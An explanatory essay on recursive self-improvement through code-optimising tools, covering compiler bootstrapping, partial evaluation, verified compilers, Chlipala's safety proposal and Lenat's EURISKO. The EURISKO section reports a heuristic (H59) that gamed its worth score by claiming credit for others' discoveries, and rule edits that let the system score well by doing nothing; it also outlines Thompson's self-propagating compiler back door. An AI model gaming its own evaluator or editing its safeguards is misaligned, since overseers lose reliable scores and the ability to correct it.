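# Recursive self-improvement through code-optimising tools, and the bootstrap problem

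## Code-optimising tools and the problem of improving them

Recursive self-improvement occurs when a system's gains make it better at producing later gains. Software is a natural place to look for it because code-optimising tools already exist. These tools take a program and return a version that scores better on a stated measure, such as speed, size or test results. Compilers, genetic search and editors built on language models all do this without needing to understand the whole program. So a system that could not fully understand its own code might still improve it with narrow tools. But the tools are code too, and the bootstrap problem is that something has to improve them if progress is to continue, whether the tools themselves, other tools or people.

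The wider idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already more capable than its designers. Self-improvement through code-optimising tools starts from much less capable programs that do one job. Programmers have applied such tools to the tools' own source code since the early 1960s, when compilers first compiled themselves.

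### How a tool improves a program

Source code is the text a programmer writes. A processor runs only simple machine instructions, so a compiler translates source code into those instructions. Most compilers contain an optimiser, which replaces stretches of code with code that gives the same result but uses fewer resources.

A program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop that starts a total at 0, adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. For n = 1,000,000, the loop does a million additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total with one addition, one multiplication and one division, however large n is. Some C compilers automatically replace the loop with the formula.

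A compiler optimises code by following rules that a person wrote into it beforehand. The alternative is to search over programs. An improver proposes changed versions of the code, and an evaluator runs tests or computes a score to determine which versions to keep. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the extreme case, in which the search covers every possible string of source code up to some length. This would find a better program if one existed within the limit, but it would take far too long, because an alphabet of 64 symbols gives about 4 × 10^180 strings of just 100 characters. Practical tools try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so a good improver is one that proposes versions likely to be better.

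### Faster programs and better ones

Replacing the loop with a formula reduces computation without changing the output. Other changes are meant to alter the output. For example, a program that plans delivery routes improves when it returns a shorter route, so checking that its answers match the old ones would be pointless. Its answers need a score instead, in this case the length of the route.

The distinction matters most when the program being optimised is itself an optimiser. Suppose an optimiser takes ten minutes to process a large program and cuts that program's running time by 20%. If it achieves the same cut when run on its own source code, it will then need eight minutes instead of ten, but it will produce the same optimised programs as before, because the rewrite preserved its behaviour. A second pass may speed it up a little more. Yampolskiy gives illustrative figures of 20% for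 the first pass and 3% for the second, with later passes converging on a fixed point, where running the tool on itself again changes nothing, so the whole sequence yields a one-off gain.

Greater speed can still contribute to later progress. An improver that works by search can try more candidates per day if it runs faster, which helps as long as extra candidates keep yielding improvements. But speed does not obviously widen the range of things the improver could ever find. Hall (2007) therefore distinguishes speed from range in *Self-improving AI*, using the example of a human-level program that could read a book in a second on hardware a thousand times as fast, but might still have the same limit on what it could learn.

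*Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) describes doctoral research that Perry completed in 1984. Perry started with two identical copies of a program. One copy altered the rules of thumb in the other, then tested it on a problem to be solved in a fixed time, such as finding a short round trip through a set of cities. After a while, the system overwrote the first copy with the improved one and the cycle began again. Perry hoped for exponential growth. The improved version found a few further improvements, but the process stopped after two or three rounds.

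Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, thought the explanation was simple. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, pointed to a limited set of rules, applicable to a limited set of problems and capable of a limited set of improvements. Once the rules had made those improvements, they might work faster, but they could not improve anything in a qualitatively new way. On this account a gain raises the rate of later gains if it lets the improver find changes that were out of its reach, or if it buys more search where more search still pays. (Later writers express the strength of the effect as a ratio, k, the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces.)

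### What it means to understand one's own code

A program can obtain a complete copy of its own source code. Programmers write short programs that print themselves, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that the technique works in general. Obtaining the code is therefore easy, but it is not the same as understanding it. "Understanding" can mean at least three things, which the example of the loop helps to distinguish.

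The weakest is knowing that a change passes tests. Someone could run the loop and the formula for every n from 1 to 100 and find that they always agree. But for n = −3, the loop never begins and returns 0, while the formula returns 3. This matters only if another part of the program ever supplies a negative number, and the tests don't show whether one does. Self-editing systems have the same problem on a larger scale. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods by which language-model agents revise their own notes, tools or code, each on six games. Most agents got better at new instances of the game they had practised on, but in 8 of the 18 pairings of method and game, the revised agent scored lower than before on instances it had already played.

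A proof that the change preserves behaviour is stronger evidence than tests. The formula is right for n = 0. If it is right for some n, then adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so it is also right for n + 1. The proof covers infinitely many cases and exposes the condition the tests missed, that n must not be negative. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this standard in a theoretical design called the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. Working systems have not adopted the standard, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that they rely instead on statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

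A proof by induction is still not much help in finding the next improvement, which calls for a model of why the design works. Here it works because 1 pairs with n, 2 with n − 1, and so on, and each pair adds up to n + 1. Anyone who understands this can also shorten 5 + 8 + 11 + 14 and every other sum with equal steps. An improver without such a model has to find each of these shortcuts separately, by chance.

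Researchers disagree about how much of the third kind of understanding self-improvement requires. Finney worried that a program grows more complex as it becomes more capable, and so becomes harder for itself to improve; if each 10% gain in ability adds 20% to its complexity, the process stalls. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that complete autonomous improvement requires a system that can simulate its own operation from an adequate description of itself, and they judge that current language models have this ability only in part. Yudkowsky, by contrast, observed in the 1999 exchange that nobody modifies an entire mind at once: "You look at a subsection, then modify that." This seems right for code with clean boundaries between its parts, and it is how an optimiser can speed up a loop in a million-line program. It is less reassuring where a change in one part disrupts another. But he also thought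 that a system unable to reason its way out of a local optimum (a design that no small change improves, though better designs exist elsewhere) probably could not understand its own design at all.

### Rice's theorem

The second kind of understanding has a mathematical limit. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour when run has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it always returns the sum from 1 to n. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which is easy to check.

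Suppose a checker could determine, for any two programs, whether they always give the same output. For any program A, we could build a new program T that first runs A, throws away the result, and then adds up the numbers from 1 to n with the loop. If A eventually stops, T gives the same output as the plain loop. If A runs for ever, T never returns anything. Using the checker to compare T with the loop would therefore determine whether A stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

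Therefore, no code-optimising tool can verify every possible change to its own code or any other. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, and particular programs are often easy to verify. A compiler can apply its rule for sums wherever it recognises the pattern and leave other code untouched. A change can also come with a proof that it is correct, which a tool can check mechanically even if the proof was hard to find.

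The same mathematics also shows that every compiler can be improved. A compiler that always produced the smallest possible program would have to recognise every program that runs for ever without doing anything and shrink it to a one-instruction loop, which again would mean solving Turing's problem. Computer scientists half-jokingly call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers. It leaves open whether the remaining improvements are large, or whether anything can find them with reasonable effort.

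### The regress and the ways out of it

Suppose tool A has made all the improvements it can. Tool B might improve A, but then B's quality sets the limit, and improving B requires a tool C. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in systems where a "meta agent" edits the agent that does the work. The paper points out that adding another agent to edit the meta agent only moves the problem up a level, and that this repeats without end.

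One solution is self-application, in which A runs on its own source code and no further tool is needed. But A can only make the same kinds of change to its own code that it can make to any code, which is how Perry's program came to a halt. Self-application also requires the skill being measured to be linked to the skill of improving programs. The link is close for a system that writes code, since editing itself is a coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues contrast this with poetry, where an agent could become a better poet without getting better at rewriting its own program.

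Tools can also improve each other. A compiler makes a search program run faster, and the search program finds new rules for the compiler. In a debate with Yudkowsky that was later published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company founded on a set of such tools. A pair of tools can stall just as a single tool can, but each might supply changes that the other would never have produced.

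The remaining source of improvement is outside labour, usually that of programmers, which has produced most of the improvement in software tools. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in the summer of 2026 that AI wrote more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, while humans still chose which part of the code the AI should improve and checked what it wrote. Yampolskiy calls such mixed arrangements indirect recursive improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai et al., 2026) takes a stricter view, under which a system has not become recursive if the growing skill lies in an outside designer.

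### Telling recursion from repetition

In practice the exits are combined, and a rising score does not show which of them produced it. An improver that never changes can make a program better round after round if the program had a lot to fix. The label "recursive self-improvement" is not much help either. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), people who build software agents now use it for loops that refine prompts, tools or stored notes around a frozen language model.

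The fixed-improver control separates the cases. An experimenter runs the system twice from the same starting point, with the same evaluator and computing budget. The improver can change along with everything else in one run but is frozen in the other. If both runs end at the same score, changing the improver contributed nothing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied the control to a system that writes training goals for a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs, the median score on a task held back for testing rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with an editable improver and to 0.213 with a frozen one. The frozen improver therefore achieved about half the gain of the editable one.

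Such a difference is evidence of recursion, but not necessarily of acceleration. Suppose the frozen run gains 10 points, then 3, then 1, while the other gains 10, then 6, then 4. The improver in the second run is getting better, but progress still slows because the easy improvements go first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a stricter criterion, under which each version must make a further improvement comparable to that of the version that produced it with less work, or a greater one with the same resources.

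The comparison can also be misleading, because a new version may win by using more computing time or by adapting to the particular tasks in the evaluator. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) therefore holds the budget fixed, scores agents on tasks that were not used to select them, and requires several successive improvements, since one favourable rewrite could be luck. Luo and colleagues note that even a clean result does not identify what the improver learned that made the difference. To identify this, they propose a second control that keeps the improved improver but withholds the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs.

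## Compilers and program specialisers run on themselves (1960s onwards)

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. Such a compiler can translate its own source code, but the first version has to be translated some other way, because no compiler for the language exists yet. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin had this problem at MIT in 1962, when they wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp. Lisp already had an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly instead of translating it first. They ran the compiler inside the interpreter, gave it its own source code as input, and got back a machine-code compiler that ran without the interpreter. Later designers often wrote the first compiler in an older language instead. *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* (Rickard, 2023) gives the examples of Go, whose first compiler was in C, and Rust, whose first was in OCaml.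 Both languages now have compilers written in themselves.

### Building a compiler three times

GCC, a free compiler for C and several other languages, normally compiles itself whenever someone builds it. GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes three stages. The compiler already on the machine translates GCC's source code, which gives the stage 1 compiler. Stage 1 translates the same source code to give stage 2, and stage 2 translates it again to give stage 3. If S is the source code and C₀ the old compiler, then:

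C₁ = C₀(S)
C₂ = C₁(S)
C₃ = C₂(S)

C₁ and C₂ usually contain different machine instructions, because different compilers produced them. But both are translations of S, so if the translations are correct, C₁ and C₂ return the same output for the same input, though one may be slower. C₂ is the output of C₁ on S, and C₃ is the output of C₂ on S, so C₂ and C₃ should be identical.

The build compares them as a test. According to the installation manual for GCC, a mismatch normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug. (On a few systems the files always differ for unrelated reasons, and the comparison is useless.)

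When GCC compiles itself, all the gain in speed comes in one step. If the old compiler is a version of GCC, the build leaves stage 1 unoptimised by default. Stage 2 runs faster because GCC's own optimiser has processed it. Stage 3 is the same program as stage 2, so the process has reached a fixed point.

Some optimisers return source code, which can go back in as input. A second pass may then find an improvement that the first pass exposed, as in Yampolskiy's illustration. But the second gain doesn't depend on having a faster optimiser. The original optimiser, run on the same once-improved code, would make exactly the same change, only more slowly. A fixed-improver control with enough time for both runs would show no difference at all. (Yudkowsky later used the optimising compiler in an argument about self-improving AI.)

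### Specialising a program to a known input

A program specialiser, also known as a partial evaluator, starts with a program that has two inputs and a fixed value for one of them. It returns a new program that needs only the other input. Take a program that raises x to the power n:

power(x, n) = 1, if n = 0
power(x, n) = x × power(x, n − 1), otherwise

Suppose n is always 3. The specialiser can carry out every step that depends only on n, and must leave the steps that depend on x. The test "n = 0" fails for 3, so the program becomes x × power(x, 2). The test fails again for 2 and for 1, which gives x × (x × (x × power(x, 0))). Now the test succeeds, and power(x, 0) becomes 1. After dropping the multiplication by 1, the specialiser returns:

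power₃(x) = x × x × x

The original program calls itself three times to cube a number, using four tests, three subtractions and three multiplications. The specialised program uses two multiplications and gives the same answer for every x.

Researchers often write *mix* for the specialiser. For a program p with known input s and unknown input d, mix(p, s) is a program that returns p(s, d) when given d.

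In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura saw that a specialiser could turn an interpreter into a compiler. An interpreter, int, takes a source program, src, and that program's input, d, and returns whatever src would return for d. Three formulas, now known as the Futamura projections, follow from this:

1. mix(int, src) = target
2. mix(mix, int) = compiler
3. mix(mix, mix) = compiler generator

In the first projection, the specialiser does all the interpreter's work that depends only on src, such as reading each instruction and determining what it means. The remaining program, target, takes d and returns the same result as src. It is therefore a translation of src into the specialiser's output language, which is what a compiler would have returned.

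The second projection applies the specialiser to itself. Anyone translating many programs from one language gives mix the same interpreter each time, so the interpreter can be treated as a known input. Specialising mix to that interpreter gives a compiler, which takes any src and returns mix(int, src). The third projection treats mix itself as the known input, and gives a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler for the language it interprets.

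Futamura had no specialiser that could carry out the second and third projections. Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard of the University of Copenhagen built the first one that worked, for a small language resembling Lisp, and described it in 1985. A specialiser working on its own code lacked some of the inner copy's inputs, so it could not tell which of that copy's decisions it could make in advance. Without this information, it produced huge compilers that repeated most of the work on every run. The Copenhagen group added a separate step that first sorted a program's operations into those that depend only on known input and the rest. In this first version, a person still had to mark by hand which function calls the specialiser should expand.

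A further self-application adds nothing. Let cogen be the compiler generator. By the third projection, cogen(p) = mix(mix, p) for every program p. If p is mix itself:

cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen

So the compiler generator, given the specialiser, returns an exact copy of itself. Before that point self-application is useful, since cogen(int) usually produces a compiler much faster than mix(mix, int) does, though both produce the same compiler.

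The kind of improvement also stays the same. Conventional specialisers can speed up a program by at most a constant factor as the unknown input grows. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and takes about n² steps for n items. Specialising it reduces the overhead per step, but it still takes about n² steps. Faster sorting methods take about n log n steps, but a specialiser has no rule for inventing one.

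### What compilers gain from watching themselves run

The argument about GCC's three stages assumes that each compiler receives only the source code. A compiler can optimise a program better with information about how that program behaves in use. In profile-guided optimisation, a programmer runs the program on typical work, records which parts run most often, and gives the record to the compiler for another build.

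An important use of the record is deciding where to place each piece of code. A processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache, and has to wait when the next instruction isn't there. Placing frequently used code together reduces the waiting. Compilers are good candidates for this rearrangement because they are large programs that suffer from these delays, and a compiler's own source code is a convenient sample of typical input.

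GCC can automate the whole procedure. It builds a version of itself that counts how often each instruction runs, compiles GCC with that version, and then uses the counts to build the final compiler. The GCC manual reports a speedup of about 7% on C programs, from experiments with the old version 3.3.

Engineers at Facebook built BOLT, a tool that rearranges a program's machine code after compilation. In *BOLT*, Panchenko, Auler and colleagues (2018) tested it on GCC and on Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler, by timing how long each took to build Clang. BOLT gave a 7.45% speedup over a GCC already optimised with profile data, and a 15.0% speedup over a Clang built with both profile data and link-time optimisation, which works across source files. The largest speedup in their compiler tests was 52.1%, on a compiler built without these earlier optimisations.

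LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives times for a similar sequence on a 48-core machine. An ordinary Clang took 253.32 seconds to build Clang. Profile data and link-time optimisation cut this to 202.72 seconds, and BOLT cut it further to 180.11, a total reduction of 29%. BOLT hardly changed the number of instructions the compiler executed. Its speedup came from fewer instruction-cache misses, which fell from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions.

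Part of the gain was specific to the workload the engineers had profiled. BOLT reduced build time by 7% when they built the MySQL database server, compared with 11% when they built Clang. Adding a profile from a MySQL build recovered some of the difference.

More recent figures are broadly similar. daily.dev's *Building a host tuned GCC to make GCC compile faster* summarises tests in which GCC 16, rebuilt with profile data, heavier optimisation and instructions suited to the particular processor, compiled four large programs 12–24% faster than a standard Linux version. The rebuild took about 72 minutes on a 16-core machine. The faster compiler would save that much time over work that would take the standard version roughly five to ten hours.

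These savings are useful, but they don't compound. The profile records how often each of Clang's rules runs when Clang compiles a given program. A faster Clang runs the same rules equally often, so a second profile should contain almost the same information as the first.

### Proebsting's estimate

If compilers gain so little from running on themselves, their progress depends mostly on people adding new optimisations. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compiler optimisation double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. At the time, processors were doubling in speed about every 18 months.

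The estimate was partly a joke. According to Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, the method was to compile a program with and without optimisation and treat the ratio of the running times as the total achievement of optimisation research. Proebsting assumed a ratio of 4, or two doublings, over 36 years, and chose both numbers so that the answer would be one doubling every 18 years.

Scott then did the experiment with a standard set of benchmark programs. On average, optimisation made ordinary programs, which mostly use whole numbers, 3.3 times as fast, and scientific programs, which mostly use decimals, 8.1 times as fast. Counting from 1955, Scott put the improvement at about 2.8% a year for ordinary programs and 4.9% for scientific ones, compared with 60% a year for hardware. The method probably understates the progress somewhat, because a modern compiler still produces fairly good code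 with its optimiser off.

Comparing an old compiler with a new one avoids this problem. A blog post with the same title as Scott's report, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared LLVM 2.7, from 2010, with LLVM 11, from 2020, on a library of programs for processing 3D models. If compiler advances doubled the speed of code every 18 years, the newer version should have produced code about 1.5 times as fast. Most of the code ran only 10–20% faster, and the newer compiler took about twice as long to compile it. The post proposes a doubling time of 50 years, "and the interval keeps growing". But programmers had already tuned this library by hand, which left less for a compiler to improve.

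Other comparisons also find slow and uneven progress. *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a study posted on LLVM's forum, tested Clang versions 8 to 20 on eight standard benchmarks. At the highest optimisation level, the average speedup over about six years of releases works out at 11%, a rate that would take nearly 40 years to double speed. Much of the gain came from a video encoder that ran 58% faster. Four of the eight programs ran fastest when compiled with an older version. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* found a faster recent rate, with average gains of 5% to 7.9% between LLVM 20 and a development version of LLVM 22. A few programs again accounted for most of the gain, including a translation program that more than doubled in speed on one machine, probably because the new version had removed a bottleneck.

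I would not put much weight on any one of these doubling times.

Measurements of compiler progress depend heavily on which programs the tester picks, and a young compiler can improve much faster than a mature one. Running speed may also be the wrong measure. Scott cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh's argument that optimisation matters most where it lets programmers write in a convenient style without making their programs slower. This could also help programmers develop the next compiler, without the gain appearing in any benchmark.

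### Verified compilers

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture how a compiler that reproduces itself exactly can still be wrong. An attacker makes two changes to a compiler's source code. The first makes the compiler add a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and the second makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once, then restores the original source code. Any compiler that the compromised compiler builds from the clean source still contains both changes. GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3 would not detect this, since both stages would contain the same changes.

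A verified compiler comes with a computer-checked proof that its output always behaves as the source program does. The best known is CompCert, a compiler for C. *Verified compilation* (Yallop, 2025) quotes a 2011 study that looked for bugs in C compilers. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, the researchers had found none of the bugs that they had found in every other compiler's middle end, where most optimisation happens.

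CompCert cannot compile itself, because it translates C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. By contrast, the developers of CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, ran it on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produced machine code and a theorem that the machine code implements the compiler correctly. No ordinary compiler took part in that translation, so Thompson's back door could not have been hidden in one. The guarantee still depends on HOL4 and on an accurate description of the processor.

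The theorem allows the compiled program to run out of memory and sets no limit on how slow it may be. CakeML's developers could remove all the compiler's optimisations and still prove the same theorem about what was left, probably with less work.

### The 2026 proposal for safe self-improvement

Adam Chlipala, who works on verified software at MIT, wants to use such compilers to study self-improving AI. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) proposes building a verified compiler that compiles itself repeatedly and, ideally, does a better job each time. The safety argument is by induction. The first compiler is proven to produce output that behaves like its input. When it compiles its own source code, the new compiler must behave like the old one, so the same guarantee holds for the new compiler. The same reasoning applies to every later version.

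With an ordinary compiler, the process would stop where GCC's does. But Chlipala wants a compiler that searches a large space of alternative programs on many processors at once. If the search has a time limit, a faster compiler tries more alternatives and may find a better translation of its own source code. Speed would then affect the output, so stages 2 and 3 would no longer have to match.

How far this goes depends on how much extra search speeds up the code. Suppose that doubling the number of alternatives searched makes the resulting code 3% faster. If someone doubles the compiler's speed, it can search twice as much in the same time and gain another 3%. That 3% is only about 0.043 of a doubling, so it allows very little further search. The reinvestment ratio k is 0.043, and the compiler ends up about 2.06 times as fast as it began, instead of twice as fast. k would reach 1 only if every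 doubling of the search doubled the speed of the code. The 3% is invented, but the small gains in the previous comparisons give little reason to expect anything close to 100%.

Adding a new kind of optimisation changes the compiler's source code, which the induction doesn't cover, so the changed compiler needs its own proof. The proposed solution is to keep the proof system fixed while the compiler changes. At the start, people choose the rules for writing statements and proofs, and an algorithm for checking them. Each new version must come with a proof in that system, much as in the Gödel machine, or with a proof that such a proof exists. Nobody has to invent a stronger system or show that it is consistent.

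This works if a fixed checker examines each new version separately. A problem arises if the compiler relies on its own proofs. Suppose a compiler replaces one piece of code with another whenever it finds a proof, in a fixed formal system, that the two are equivalent. To prove this compiler correct, the same system would have to prove that any two programs it proves equivalent really are equivalent. But by Löb's theorem, if a system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it also proves the statement. The system would therefore prove every pair of programs equivalent, including pairs that are not. So a sound system cannot prove this compiler correct, even though the compiler is correct.

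The compiler could avoid this problem by accepting only proofs in a weaker system that the fixed one can show to be sound. It could also attach a proof to each piece of output for the outside checker to examine, but this gives up the single guarantee covering all future versions. Either way, the trust has to come from outside the compiler. ezyang (2011) describes the same need in typecheckers that certify themselves. A checker that approved everything would also approve itself, so the first proof for the language F* had to come from another system, Coq (now Rocq).

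The harder objection concerns what to prove. Chlipala describes a compiler serving many customers, each with confidential source code. The usual theorem allows any correct translation, so the compiler could choose translations that reveal one customer's code to another. The time it takes could also leak information. Chlipala proposes that people define a menu of fixed, safe behaviours and let the system choose one. For more general AI, Chlipala imagines a menu of different ways to design factories, all of which respect human rights.

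Someone would have to write that menu, and respect for human rights is much harder to define than two programs giving the same output. In another post Chlipala argues that formal specifications should replace natural language because natural language is too ambiguous for software that nobody will audit. That may be right, but someone would still have to write the specifications. Compilers are an unusually easy case because the source program already specifies what the compiled program must do. The same requirement rules out any change meant to alter the program's results, such as one that finds shorter delivery routes.

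## EURISKO and rules that rewrite rules (1976 to 1984)

Compilers and specialisers apply rules that people wrote and never add new ones. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that would add its own rules. Lenat's rules were heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work, and he meant them to make discoveries.

Lenat's first program, AM (Automated Mathematician), dates from 1976 and could not add to its own rules. It started with about 110 concepts from set theory and 243 rules, called heuristics, for defining new concepts. *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* describes one of Lenat's favourites: if a function sometimes returns an extreme value, look at the inputs that produce it. The intersection of two sets is sometimes empty, so AM collected pairs of sets whose intersection is empty, which gave it the concept of disjoint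 sets. AM also arrived at prime numbers, though Lenat had to recognise and name them.

AM stored each definition as a short Lisp program. The program for "set of sets" checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM could make such substitutions without any model of what they meant. But as it built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the substitutions seldom produced anything useful. Lenat concluded at the time that AM needed new heuristics.

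### Heuristics as data

AM's successor, EURISKO, stores heuristics and concepts as the same kind of record, which Lenat (1983) calls a unit. Each unit has fields called slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game has slots for its power and range, while the unit for a heuristic has slots for its conditions and actions. Units also have a worth, a score from 0 to 1000 that changes with experience. Heuristics act on units and are themselves units, so a heuristic can edit other heuristics or itself.

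EURISKO keeps an agenda of tasks, each with a list of reasons for doing it. A typical task is to find examples of prime palindromes. EURISKO chooses a broad topic, takes the task with the strongest reasons, and runs the relevant heuristics until they finish or exceed their time limit. It then records the results and may put a failed task back on the agenda with other tasks that could help it succeed. Lenat stored this control loop as units too, so that EURISKO could improve it, but its edits to the loop always caused bugs.

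The first attempts to have heuristics edit each other also failed. Each heuristic consisted of one block of Lisp for its conditions and another for its actions. Many blocks were over a page long, and almost any blind change to that much code breaks it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into specialised slots. For example, many heuristics finished by printing something, so he gave printing its own slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO also defined new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

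### One heuristic, edited and rejected

Lenat traces an edit to a heuristic called H12. Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower test for whether it was. The quick test joined its conditions with "and".

H12 had often been successful. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a good record, so EURISKO added a task to generalise H12. When it reached the task, a further heuristic changed the "and" in H12 to "or" and saved the result as a new heuristic, H12′. As a hypothetical example, a test that required a task to be about numbers and have few known examples would now accept a task that met either condition.

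H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12, but it passed the slow test no more often, and the quick test took about as long as before. The edit had therefore only created extra work. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a condition, another generalising any quick test, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. Most were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how it performed. It permanently kept the first and a variant of the second.

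This was slightly recursive, because the new rules affected how EURISKO edited later heuristics. They saved time by ruling out a type of bad edit, but they couldn't suggest good ones.

### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO is best known for winning tournaments of *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered the game by hand as 146 units and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to the design the game's publishers had calculated to be best. EURISKO varied the fleet, at first randomly, and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner. Rules that fit earlier battles then guided later changes.

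One rule was to choose nearly extreme values. The final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships permitted, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, an opponent with 20 large ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of EURISKO's specific designs useless or illegal, but most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. The "nearly extreme" rule quickly led to a ship with almost no defences, which played a key part in a new fleet's win in 1982. Some of what EURISKO had learned therefore made later design work easier.

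But EURISKO had help from Lenat. It ran overnight for 1,300 hours of computing time in all, and each morning he deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He put his own share of the credit at about 60%, and thought that some of the flawed heuristics would otherwise have wasted enormous amounts of time. Another finalist in 1981 brought a similar but less extreme fleet. Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

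Circuit design took about ten times as much computing. EURISKO started by combining regions of semiconductor with electric fields, and soon rediscovered standard components such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, judged this level too detailed, and the search moved to the paths that current takes through a device. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then led to a compact device that performs the logical operations NAND and OR at the same time. Only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

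### Edits to EURISKO's own code

Lenat also created units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of EURISKO's own functions. Lisp has several tests for equality. EQUAL compares the contents of two structures, while EQ is faster because it only checks whether they are the same object in memory. From examples, EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. One of its general heuristics was to replace a function with a faster one that can often do the same job. EURISKO specialised this into a Lisp programming rule to use EQ instead of EQUAL where possible.

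EURISKO then applied the rule to its own source code. A few edits were improvements, but most introduced bugs, since two lists can have the same contents without being the same object. An optimising compiler would make the substitution only where it could show that the result would be the same, whereas EURISKO made it on the basis that it often worked.

EURISKO edited functions more successfully when Lenat had already divided them into slots. Each slot held a small piece of code with a known format and purpose, so EURISKO could change it meaningfully. Lenat had supplied most of the understanding needed to edit the code when he divided it up.

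### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so received credit for discoveries that other heuristics had made.

H59 is an early example of a self-modifying system exploiting its own scoring. Heuristics could change the evaluator and any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the program where EURISKO could not modify it. This protected the scoring, but meant that only Lenat could improve that code.

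EURISKO also failed in ways that did not involve false credit. Lenat later recalled mornings when he found that it had done nothing for most of the night. It had changed its own rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Lenat forbade this with another rule that EURISKO could not modify. EURISKO also produced a heuristic that recommended deleting all machine-written heuristics, and this heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

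### Why EURISKO ran out of steam

Lenat reports that in about 500 hours of work in mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had supplied 50 heuristics, so if the new ones were as productive as the originals, the reinvestment ratio k would be 11/50, or 0.22, and the set would grow to about 64 heuristics and stop. This is a rough estimate, since a longer run might have found more, and one excellent heuristic could be worth more than ten ordinary ones.

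Lenat came to think that 100 hand-written heuristics might produce 1,000 discoveries, and that 100 heuristics for finding heuristics might produce 1,000 heuristics and therefore 10,000 discoveries. Each extra level multiplies the output, but the top-level heuristics stop working after a dozen or so uses, and then a person has to write more.

Lenat explained this in two ways. In the first, he and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that how a program represents its ideas is crucial to discovery. AM's simple edits worked because a small change to a short Lisp program for a mathematical concept often gives another meaningful concept. Heuristics written in Lisp lack this property, so the same edits usually ruined them. EURISKO improved after Lenat introduced smaller slots, which supports this explanation, although he changed much else over those six years. On this view, EURISKO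 would have needed to keep inventing better representations as its ideas became more complicated.

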